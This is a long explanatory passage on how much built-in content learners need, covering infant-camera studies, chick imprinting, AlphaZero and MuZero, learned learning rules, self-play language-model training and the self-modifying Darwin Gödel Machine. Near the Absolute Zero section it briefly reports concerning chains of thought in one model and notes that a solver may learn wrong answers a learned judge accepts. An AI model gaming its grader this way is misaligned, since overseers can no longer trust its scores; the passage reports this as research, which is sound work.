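A general learner can also get a surprising amount from what one baby sees and hears. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) describes about 500 hours of video from head-mounted cameras that three children wore for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. One child's camera recorded 221 of those hours, which is about 2 per cent of what the child saw in that time, assuming twelve waking hours a day.

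In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake trained a network on part of those 221 hours. They paired video frames with the words an adult was speaking at that moment, and the network learned to tell true pairs from false ones. It learned to match words with pictures of the things they name without being told what any word meant. This is good evidence that learning the first nouns doesn't require built-in knowledge of those nouns or of the objects they name.

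The pairs are hard to learn from, because adults often mention things that are out of view or lost in clutter. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by giving a network a bias towards treating a scene as a set of separate objects. On a test of matching words to images, it scored 2.6 percentage points higher than the earlier model, which achieved most of the same score without the bias.

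Matching nouns to pictures is a small part of language, and the network may have benefited from the child's initial content. The child decided where to turn its head and what to crawl towards, and adults tend to talk about whatever a child is looking at. A camera on a shelf would probably have recorded much less useful data. The original result also came from only one child. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) used automatic transcription to obtain seven times as much data and to prepare the same kind of training with data from all three children.

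### Chicks and transformers in the same room

Human babies' experiences are too varied to reproduce exactly for a machine. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University uses newborn chicks because an experimenter can control everything they see. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) compared chicks with transformers that learn from images.

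The chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week alone in a chamber where a screen showed one object rotating through only 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on the first object they see, which means they become attached to it and try to stay near it. In the second week, the researchers showed this object on one screen, often from a new angle, and an unfamiliar object on another. The chicks spent more time near the familiar object, whichever of the 11 new angles it was shown from, even though changing the angle could alter the image more than changing the object did.

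To give the networks matching experience, the researchers built the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around. They collected 80,000 images for each version of the chamber at ten images a second, which amounts to a little over two hours of viewing. Without any labels, each network learned to give similar internal descriptions to images that occurred within 300 milliseconds of each other and different descriptions to images further apart. The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier to use those descriptions to tell the two objects apart.

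Transformers of every size did at least as well as the chicks, although the smallest scored lower than the others. Untrained transformers did worst, and performance rose steadily with the number of training images, so the ability came from experience. These transformers have no built-in assumption that neighbouring parts of an image belong together. Convolutional networks, which do, scored 7.3 per cent higher on the same images, so built-in knowledge of space was useful but not essential.

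Pandey and colleagues conclude that a generic learning system with no hard-coded knowledge of objects or space is enough for this task. But their learning rule supplied something close to such knowledge. It treated images 300 milliseconds apart as views of the same thing, which amounts to assuming that the world changes slowly and that objects last. Those assumptions are much of what McCarthy wanted to build in. The classifier also learned from labelled images of both objects, from up to 11 angles, whereas the chicks had no labels. In a further test without labels, the networks still scored well above chance.

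It is hard to tell whether chicks or the networks need less data. As a rough estimate, a chick takes in about 430,000 images on its first day and 3 million in a week, assuming its brain learns from ten images a second and it sleeps half the time. The networks had only 80,000 different images but went through them 100 times, for a total of 8 million.

Even if a generic learner can do the task, chicks may do it in another way. But they need the right experience. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, the same laboratory raised some chicks with a solid-looking object and others with a line drawing of it. The first group learned to recognise their object, and the second failed. So chicks don't hatch already able to recognise whatever shape they see.

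Unlike the network, the chick has a reason to use what it learns. It approaches the object it has imprinted on without being taught to. The transformer produced a good description of the object but did nothing with it until the researchers attached a classifier and specified what to look for.

### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

Drives like the chick's are central to a hypothesis by Steve Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he proposes that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume only runs algorithms that start with no useful content, like a neural network with random weights or an empty memory. This Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, the striatum, the cerebellum, the hippocampus and the amygdala. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, forms a Steering Subsystem that the genome specifies in detail.

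The Steering Subsystem supplies innate drives and reactions, such as hunger, pain and an interest in faces. Its signals train the Learning Subsystem and direct its attention. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* links this to a 2016 idea that evolution built many specialised cost functions, or measures of error, each of which trains a different part of the cortex. A baby might inherit a crude detector that turns its head towards anything like a face, while its cortex learns what its mother looks like.

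A cortex that learns from scratch can still have an elaborate design. If Byrnes is right, a baby starts with almost no knowledge, but much of what it finds rewarding and pays attention to is built in. A designer who copied only the cortex would have a powerful learner with nothing to direct its learning.

Several findings fit this division. Surveys of cell types across the whole brain have found the greatest variety of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex and cerebellum contain enormous numbers of neurons of fewer types. This would be expected if most of the detail in the genome specified the steering circuits. Some of the evidence for core knowledge also suggests a role for regions below the cortex. Newborns perceive a half-hidden moving rod as one object only when it moves in rapid jumps, which Spelke takes as a sign that they rely on the superior colliculus, a part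 of the brainstem.

But this example also counts against the idea that the inheritance is mostly reward and attention. A circuit that treats two moving ends as one rod contains an assumption about how objects behave. That assumption is still knowledge rather than a drive, even if the circuit is in the brainstem. The deer mouse's burrow counts against the idea too, since a general urge to dig would not produce the tunnels of one particular species.

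Other evidence suggests that the supposedly blank regions may not start blank. Young rats use the hippocampus to form a map of their surroundings the first time they leave the nest. Zador reads this as an innate scaffold that experience fills in. Byrnes can accept that if the scaffold is only a learning algorithm, but Spelke's work on navigation suggests something more specific. Toddlers who have lost their bearings in a rectangular room find their way by the distances and directions of the walls and ignore the bright colour of one wall, as rats do, whereas a fully general learner should use whichever clue works. Number is a similar case. When infants look at groups of dots, the same part of the cortex is active that adults use for arithmetic. The infants in that study were not newborns, though, so the region could have acquired this role through learning.

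Activity before birth makes the blank slate hypothesis harder to test. If the cortex spends months learning from signals that the body generates, it could contain a lot of knowledge at birth and still have started from scratch. To settle the question, researchers would have to show that some of that knowledge appears even when they block every signal the cortex could have learned it from.

The cortex might also contain inherited shortcuts that save time without being necessary. If so, a program that learned from scratch might end up in much the same state as a human cortex, only later. The networks of Shuvaev and colleagues similarly gained a head start from their genomes and then learned at the usual rate. A nearly blank seed would then be more feasible, as long as it had the extra time. The steering circuits would be harder to leave out, because they influence what a person comes to value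 as well as what a person learns, and nobody has a complete list of them.

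## How blank were the systems said to learn from nothing?

Engineers can list what they put into a program, whereas nobody can list everything a baby inherits. Several programs since 2017 have "Zero" in their names or were described by their makers as learning tabula rasa. Their designs are published, so readers can check those labels against the five kinds of initial content: architecture, learning rule, knowledge, goals and training environment.

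### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, learned first from expert human games and in 2016 defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games.

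AlphaGo Zero has one neural network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability for each move (p) and an estimate of who will win (v). The network starts with random numbers and improves in a loop:

1. In each position, the program explores a tree of possible continuations 1,600 times, using the network to choose which moves to explore and to judge the positions it reaches.
2. It plays a move that the search explored often, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
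3. The rules determine the winner (z), scored as +1 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to the search's own preferences (π) and v moves closer to z.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

The search technique, Monte Carlo tree search, has to balance promising moves against neglected ones. At each point in the tree it follows the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average estimate of the positions found beyond that move and

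U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move).

P is the network's probability for the move and c is a constant. Suppose the search has passed through a position 100 times. A move with a probability of 0.4 and 79 visits gets a bonus of 0.05c, while a move with a probability of 0.1 and 3 visits gets 0.25c. The search will therefore try the less likely move again unless that move's results so far have been clearly worse.

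In step 4, the training procedure reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. If the network estimated 0.2 for a player who went on to win, the first part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second part is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. Because the search looks ahead, it usually picks stronger moves than the network would alone, so the network always has a better player to imitate.

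AlphaGo Zero showed that human examples were unnecessary for Go. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but also had human games and hand-made features. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games alone. It was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

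### What DeepMind's programmers supplied

Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge of Go they had built in. They gave the program the rules, including the legal moves in every position, and a scoring method that works even when players stop before settling every boundary. They also shaped the network's input like the board and used the fact that a Go position is equivalent under all eight rotations and reflections.

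That list covers knowledge of Go but not the general-purpose machinery, which mattered a great deal. The researchers measured strength in Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The fully trained network scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. In another test, they trained several network designs on the same games. Replacing older layers with residual layers, a design from image recognition, added more than 600 points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more.

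The architecture may also have affected the order in which the program learned Go concepts. Human beginners soon learn about ladders (capturing sequences that can run across the whole board), but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. Its convolutional layers apply the same small pattern detectors all over the board, so long-range patterns were probably harder to learn.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which, unlike AlphaGo Zero, did not use Go's symmetries and also played chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It won 90 of 100 games against the shogi champion Elmo, and 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

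AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours on 5,000 specialised chips. Each game's result (a win, draw or loss) carries at most 1.6 bits, so the results together carry at most about 70 million bits. The rest of what it learned came from the simulator.

AlphaZero's makers still supplied a table of 4,672 possible chess moves and a description of the board in 119 layers, covering the pieces, recent positions and special rules such as castling. They also adjusted the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves in each game. When they replaced the board-shaped table of moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost the same.

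AlphaZero is also less general than its name suggests. The learning method that people wrote was general, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Marcus's critique and MuZero

The cognitive scientist Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected to calling these programs blank slates. Marcus describes any mind as

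cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a is its innate algorithms, r its innate ways of representing things, k its innate knowledge and e its experience. A true blank slate would have r and k at zero and a close to zero. AlphaGo Zero had substantial amounts of all three, since tree search is an algorithm, the grid is a representation and the rules are knowledge. The formula has no term for goals, though DeepMind's programmers supplied the aim of winning too.

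Marcus also counts what the designers knew. Most of the 17 people who wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper knew Go very well, one had been European champion four times, and ten had worked on the previous AlphaGo. They already knew that tree search suited the game, so the program didn't have to learn this.

On this view, AlphaGo Zero's success illustrates "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with". Marcus compared it with a blanker system DeepMind had built for Atari video games. That system started with the screen pixels, the score and the joystick moves, but no rules or tree search. Marcus guessed that DeepMind had tried it on Go without success and never reported the failure. He also conceded that nobody had systematically tested which built-in knowledge helps across many kinds of problem.

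Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, tested part of the argument by removing the rules from the search. AlphaZero's search had used them to find the position after each move, to exclude illegal moves and to recognise the end of a game. A new program, MuZero, learned a substitute made of three functions:

- one turns the observed board or screen into an internal state, which is just a set of numbers;
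- one takes a state and a possible action, and predicts the next state and any immediate reward;
- one takes a state, and predicts good actions and the eventual result.

MuZero's training penalises errors in the predicted actions, results and rewards, but it doesn't require the internal state to look like a chess position. MuZero could therefore represent the game in any way that made its plans work.

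MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, with a smaller network. It also set a record on 57 Atari games, with a median score about 20 times that of human testers. It used 20 billion frames per Atari game, or about ten and a half years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A version designed to learn from less experience used 39 days of play per game and scored about seven times the human level.

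Marcus had expected that a system able to play both board games and video games would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's earlier systems. He was at least partly wrong, because MuZero played both with less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero. But MuZero still used tree search, the part Marcus had stressed most. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced search-based training with a standard method on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

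The rules also remained in the training environment. MuZero played its actual games in a simulator that listed the legal moves in the current position, carried out the chosen one and scored the result. For chess, the designers extended the network's input from the last 8 positions to the last 100 to account for the rule that a game can end in a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move.

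### Programs that learn how to learn

People had written the learning rules of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used a computer to search for the learning rule itself. Each candidate is a program with three parts. Setup prepares a small memory, Predict gives an answer for one example, and Learn changes the memory after the right answer arrives. All three start empty, and the search can fill them with 65 mathematical operations of the sort taught by high school, such as multiplication and sines. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and all concepts from machine learning.

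The search imitates evolution. It keeps a population of programs and repeatedly removes the oldest, picks about ten at random, copies the best of them and makes a random change to the copy. Useful programs are extremely rare. Even for a very easy task, with the search narrowed to the operations and program lengths of a known solution, random guessing found only one acceptable program in 10 million. In the main experiments, 10,000 processes each tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, for a total of 9 to 43 trillion programs over five days.

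In a narrowed search, evolution reinvented a simple neural network and the standard way of training it. With the wider choice of operations, it produced programs that learn to distinguish two categories of small photographs. The best one classified 84.06 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 82.22 per cent for a simple hand-designed neural network and 77.65 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Evolution also adapted the programs to the training time available. When the researchers allowed only a short time, all 30 runs produced programs that made smaller and smaller adjustments as training went on, compared with 3 out of 30 when there was more time.

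Real and colleagues acknowledge that their search still had a human bias. Programs handled one example at a time and could not contain loops, which ruled out some of the most important modern techniques. The researchers also retuned the constants in the winning program before the final test. People had labelled the photographs and written the evolutionary procedure, which never changed.

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2025) applied a similar idea to agents that learn from rewards. The learning rule is a neural network that starts with random numbers, so at first it changes the agents at random. Many agents play different games while learning by the same rule. The system then calculates how a small change to the rule would have affected their performance, and adjusts the rule to improve it.

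Each agent also makes extra predictions that the designers gave no meaning, and the rule learns what to use them for. After training, these predictions contained information about upcoming large rewards and how varied the agent's future choices would be.

| Learned rule | Games used to discover it | New games used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
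| Disco103 | The Atari games, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

On Atari, Disco57 averaged 13.86 on a scale where a human tester scores 1, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). It beat every earlier hand-designed rule, but it had been developed on those same games. The results on new games are stronger evidence that it had found a general way to learn. Oh and colleagues report that their rules outperformed or competed with the best existing methods on several benchmarks of new games, including games with very different screens and controls.

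The discovery took about 34.2 billion steps of experience across the 57 games, according to *GREMLIN* (2026). That later project used practice games generated by a program and needed only 224.8 million steps, about 150 times fewer. Its agents were much smaller and received a short list of numbers instead of images, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

### Zero data on top of a pretrained model

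Some training methods for language models are also called "zero", but there the word has a much narrower meaning. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed the human-written exercises that developers normally use to train a model to reason. The model invents and solves its own exercises instead.

Every exercise consists of a short Python program, an input and the output that the program produces. The model sees part of this and has to work out the rest:

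- in deduction, it gets the program and the input, and predicts the output;
- in abduction, it gets the program and the output, and looks for a suitable input;
- in induction, it gets examples of inputs and outputs, and writes the program.

A Python interpreter runs the code, rejects exercises that don't work and checks the answers. The model also earns a reward for inventing useful exercises. The reward for each exercise is the share of the model's attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail. An exercise that the model solves once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875.

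After this training, the model's combined average in coding and mathematics was 1.8 points higher than the best earlier models trained directly from a base model. Some of those earlier models had used tens of thousands of human-selected examples. So a model can improve its reasoning a great deal without human exercises. But Zhao and colleagues started from models that had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code, and the results depended heavily on the starting model.

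| Starting model | Measure | Gain from self-made exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Coding model, 3 billion adjustable numbers | Overall | 5.7 points |
| Coding model, 7 billion | Overall | 10.2 points |
| Coding model, 14 billion | Overall | 13.2 points |
| General model, 7 billion | Mathematics | 10.9 points |
| Coding model, 7 billion | Mathematics | 15.2 points |

Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter coding model scored 3.6 points below the general model in mathematics, and afterwards it scored 0.7 points above it. Both models had the same kind of self-play, so the difference in their gains must come largely from their pretraining. Both also got better at mathematics by practising only on code, which suggests that they already had much of the mathematical knowledge and learned to use it better. Larger models gained more, which fits this explanation, though they may also learn more from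 each exercise.

The same loop would probably fail if it started with a network of random weights. An untrained network would almost never write a valid Python program, so nearly all its attempts would earn the same penalty for bad formatting, and training would have no better attempts to reinforce. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because its simulator offered only legal moves and every game ended with a winner. A blank learner needs an environment in which even random behaviour sometimes gets useful feedback.

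Zhao and colleagues also found that one of the models they trained, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, occasionally wrote concerning chains of thought. They called this an "uh-oh moment" and took it as a reason to work on safer training. An occasional observation in one model doesn't show whether self-play caused the behavior or whether the tendency was already there after pretraining. Either way, training without human exercises did not remove the need to check what the model was learning.

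R-Zero, another 2025 method, trains a challenger that sets problems together with a solver that answers them. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes the pair as evolving "from scratch", though both are language models. It also reports that such methods often do poorly on open-ended factual questions because they lack varied data and tools. *Dr. Zero* therefore trains agents that can search for information, which gives them access to human knowledge through the environment.

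Other successors have removed further kinds of training data. Earlier self-training methods for models that handle images typically needed some pictures to start. In *MM-Zero* (2026), one copy of the model generates a visual concept and a question about it, another writes code that draws the picture, and a third answers the question. *LongZero* (2026) applies the approach to reasoning over long texts, and *G-Zero* (2026) to open-ended writing, where no interpreter can check the answer. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and the solver. A learned judge is a weaker check than a Python interpreter, since the solver may learn to give wrong answers that the judge accepts.

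### What people removed and what they always kept

| | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | MuZero | AutoML-Zero | Disco57 | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Network shaped to the board, tree search | The same kind of network and search, with room for a learned model | Small memory, 65 operations, three empty functions | Networks for the agents and for the rule | Large language model |
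| Learning rule | Written by people | Written by people | Evolved, by a procedure that people wrote | Learned, by a procedure that people wrote | Written by people |
| Knowledge | Rules; in AlphaGo Zero, also symmetries | No rules inside the search | None about the images | None about the games | Everything absorbed in pretraining |
| Goals | Win | Win or score points | Few errors on labelled images | High game scores | Right answers and exercises of useful difficulty |
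| Training environment | Perfect simulator, copies of itself | Board-game and Atari simulators | Photographs with human labels | 57 Atari games | Python interpreter, three types of exercise |
| What it learned | How to play | How to play and how the game works | How to learn from examples | How to learn from rewards | Better reasoning about code and mathematics |

Knowledge of the task was the easiest kind of content to remove. Self-play made human games unnecessary, a learned model replaced the rules in the search, and evolution found a respectable learning rule in a search space that contained no machine learning. In each case the designers used a great deal of computation to make up for the missing knowledge. Absolute Zero is the exception, because it has more built-in knowledge than all the others combined and removes only the exercises.

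In every case people kept control of the goal and chose an environment that could score behaviour automatically, millions of times, with little or no ambiguity. Games, labelled photographs and short programs all allow this. Running a company or looking after a patient doesn't, because the results arrive slowly and people disagree about which results are good. The successes therefore show only that a system can succeed from almost no initial knowledge where such a score exists.

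People also wrote each system's outermost procedure for making improvements, and none of the systems changed it. Real and colleagues mention earlier attempts by Lenat and Schmidhuber to find programs that improve themselves, and say that they dropped the self-improvement requirement. AutoML-Zero and Disco57 automate the job that Turing gave to the human experimenter, but a seed AI would also have to improve the procedure that does this job.

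## Is it better to start from human text or from almost nothing?

AlphaZero and MuZero show how far a nearly blank program can get when a simulator scores its results. Most AI companies nevertheless build their best systems by pretraining them on human text and then applying reinforcement learning. Critics of this approach include Rich Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who helped create AlphaGo and its successors. Each has now founded a company to build a system that learns from its own experience.

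### What the Bitter Lesson rules out

Their case rests partly on history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation win in the end, "by a large margin". He attributed this to the falling cost of computing. Far more computing power becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, but researchers usually work as if theirs will stay the same, which would make human knowledge one of the few ways to get better results.

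Suppose the cost of computation halves every two years, and a team builds knowledge into its program that is worth a tenfold increase in computing power. After three years, the same budget buys only 2.8 times as much computation as at the start, so the team is still well ahead of a rival that uses a general method. After seven years it buys 11 times as much, and the rival has caught up. The team was right to build in the knowledge if it needed results within three years.

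Sutton gave computer vision as an example in a lecture at MIT, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Programs that learned their own ways of processing images did better than programs with hand-written skills such as detecting edges. He said that building in knowledge is satisfying in the short term, but progress then levels off and the knowledge can even hinder it.

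This is a generalisation from past cases. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview, Sutton called it an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70 years. In *A Better Lesson*, published within about a week of Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that it suited a fashion among newcomers to AI for putting massive computing power into learning networks instead of designing specialised structures. AlphaGo Zero benefited from both learning and specialised design, since it did better without human games but relied on layers people had designed for image recognition.

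Language models only partly fit the lesson. Nobody entered their knowledge by hand, and they improve with more computation, but they are trained on text full of human knowledge. Sutton described them at MIT as both an example and a counterexample. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* reports a harsher view, that developers program knowledge into the models at design time. "Program" is a stretch, since developers choose the text but don't decide what each adjustable number in the network will represent.

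The lesson makes most sense as a warning about content that cannot keep growing along with computing power:

| Where the content comes from | What limits the supply |
|---|---|
| Rules that programmers write | The programmers' time |
| Human text | How much people have written |
| The system's own experience | Computing power, and how fast the system can act and see results |

On this reading, text is much better than hand-written rules, but systems that learn from experience will eventually overtake systems that learn only from text. That doesn't mean a system should avoid text at the start. Patel pointed out that supporters of language models also expect most future computation to go into learning from experience, and only want to begin with a pretrained model. Sutton conceded that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but said that in practice it always has been. He speculated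 that this is because researchers get locked into the approach.

### The argument that human data has a ceiling

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that a system can become competent at a great many tasks by imitating people, but argue that imitation alone probably cannot take it past people in many important subjects. Developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong system, and that data doesn't include theorems nobody has thought of yet.

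Silver and Sutton see another limit in how developers reward language models. Often a person judges an answer before anybody has acted on it, so the model cannot learn a better strategy that the judge fails to appreciate. They want "grounded" rewards, which depend on what actually happens. Somebody who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which should teach a system more than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Exam results could reward a language tutor, and measurements of tensile strength could reward a system that designs materials. The agent they envision would learn continuously over months or years, and would act through computers and laboratory equipment as well as conversation.

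In the same paper, Silver and Sutton imagine agents trained on the ideas of earlier societies. An agent trained 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in objects. One trained 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and one trained 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics. To move past each of these views, people had to form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their principles. Without such contact with the world, they write, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

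The example is a convincing argument for experiments, but it doesn't support starting blank. The physicists who went beyond Newton had all studied Newton first. Their education gave them some false beliefs, along with the mathematics and instruments they used to discover the errors. An agent trained on the books of 1726 and then given a laboratory would probably reach modern physics sooner than one given only the laboratory.

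The most famous example of a machine going beyond human judgement has the same limitation. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, recalls move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which expert commentators took for a mistake but which helped to win the game. Human raters might well have marked it down, which counts against using human opinion as the reward. But this version of AlphaGo had learned from human games before it improved by reinforcement learning, so move 37 also shows that a system can start from human examples and still surprise the experts.

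AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, is one of Silver and Sutton's own examples. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated another 100 million with the help of a program that checks proofs. That ratio fits their prediction that experience will dwarf human data, but the use of human proofs at the start is hard to reconcile with Sutton's remark that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly.

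### How OaK is supposed to work

OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's design for an agent that needs no human data. It begins with four parts that many reinforcement learning agents have. Perception turns what the agent senses into features that describe its situation. A policy chooses actions, a value function estimates how well things are going, and a transition model predicts the result of an action.

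The value function lets the agent learn before the final result arrives. Suppose a chess agent estimates its chance of winning at 50 per cent, captures a bishop, and raises the estimate to 70 per cent. That rise immediately reinforces the capture. Sutton thinks the same mechanism could guide someone through ten years of building a company. To Turing's worry that rewards carry too little information, he answers that the transition model learns from everything the agent senses, of which reward is a small but crucial part.

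What OaK adds is a way for the agent to invent its own intermediate goals. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, lists five steps in its announcement of a talk by Sutton. His example of a baby playing with a noisy toy shows roughly how they might go:

1. **Create a feature.** The baby starts to notice when the toy is making its sound.
2. **Pose a subproblem.** It tries to get the sound to happen again.
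3. **Learn to solve it.** It finds that shaking the toy works. The solution is an "option", a way of behaving together with a point at which to stop.
4. **Learn a model of the solution.** It learns what shaking leads to, for instance that a parent looks round.
5. **Plan with the model.** When it wants attention, it can now consider "shake the toy" as a single action, without planning each movement of the arm.

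The agent can use the results to form new features, such as "a parent is looking", and so build higher abstractions on lower ones. According to the blogger galtay's notes on Sutton's slides, all the steps run in parallel. The agent ranks its features, creates subproblems only for the best ones, and keeps a record of how useful everything has been.

In *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton's abstract for a talk at the AI conference NeurIPS, the agent also learns a separate step size for each of its adjustable numbers, which determines how much that number changes after an error. This would presumably let the agent protect what it knows well while quickly revising what it doesn't.

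Sutton thinks the core of such an agent could fit into about five pages of code. At 3,000 characters a page and eight bits a character, that is 120,000 bits, compared with the billion that Turing guessed for an adult mind. The estimate leaves out the world the agent lives in and the reward function, which Sutton says can be anything from winning at chess to collecting nuts.

Sutton cannot yet show a large example of OaK. Neural networks that keep learning tend to gradually lose the ability to learn, or to overwrite what they learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. OaK also needs a reliable way to make new features out of old ones. Sutton said at MIT that solutions were beginning to take shape, and later, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called forgetting "totally curable".

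Sutton told Patel that when a network generalises well, it is because researchers tried different designs until they found one that did, since nothing in the usual training procedure makes it happen. This may be too pessimistic, because Goldblum and colleagues found that even untrained networks favour simple patterns. But if Sutton is right, five pages of code will have to replace a lot of human trial and error, or contain the results of it.

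OaK, as Sutton describes it, is also closer to Turing's child machine than to a seed AI. The agent builds its own concepts, skills and step sizes, but the five pages of instructions for doing so stay the same.

### Two companies that want to start without text

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, based in London. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Its head of reinforcement learning is Junhyuk Oh, who worked on the learned learning rules Disco57 and Disco103.

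In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describe the planned system as a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, from basic movements to new science, with "No pre-training. No imitation." This plan is stricter than the one in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which describes building on today's foundations. Huang and Lin also write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". Somebody has to build that world, and a good teaching environment could contain a great deal of human knowledge about what to learn and in what order.

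Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the lab's algorithms learn as events happen, without storing or replaying data. The lab's long-term aim is to build an agent with a trillion adjustable numbers that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much as a few light bulbs. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* quotes Sutton as calling present deep learning methods "weak and inefficient".

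The two companies seem to disagree about where a blank agent should learn. Ineffable plans a purpose-built world. Oak Lab starts from the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the real world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations for as long as it operates. This is a good argument for continual learning, but it doesn't determine how much the agent should know at the start, because it applies to a person with a university degree as much as to a newborn.

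Reports on both companies describe their plans, staff and funding, but no results. BetaKit said at the launch that Oak Lab was in its earliest stages. In September 2026, Ineffable confirmed its new hires to Kahn but declined to comment further. The best evidence for their approach is still the earlier work on games.

### What a pretrained start is worth

The practical reason to start with text is that a learner has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from rewards. In a task that takes 20 decisions in a row, each with ten options of which one is right, a blank agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts. If pretraining has taught an agent to choose correctly 80 per cent of the time, it succeeds with probability 0.8²⁰, or about once in 87 attempts, and reinforcement learning can start to work. Designers of blank systems therefore need an environment that gives frequent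 feedback or, as in OaK, an agent that sets itself easier problems first.

Patel made a version of this argument to Sutton, calling imitation a good prior for later learning. Sutton replied that a prior has to be a first guess about some truth, and that a language model has no truth to guess at. In his view, the model learns what a person would say, whereas an agent needs to know what will happen and which actions achieve its goal.

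The objection is reasonable for a model that only imitates, but it is much weaker once reinforcement learning adds a goal, because the model's habits then become guesses that results can confirm or correct. In the 20-step task, the reward is the same whether or not the agent's 80 per cent came from copying people. Sutton's stronger point is that unexpected results during use do not permanently change most language models. But *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it does not.

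### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, a practical relative of the Gödel machine that drops Schmidhuber's demand for proof and tests each change instead. The system started with one coding agent, a program that used a pretrained language model to write software. The agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The language model stayed fixed, and the agent could change only the code around it.

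The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats a loop:

1. It picks an agent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few descendants have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The chosen agent studies the record of its own test results and proposes an improvement to itself.
3. It writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, starting with ten and going on to more if it does well.
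5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

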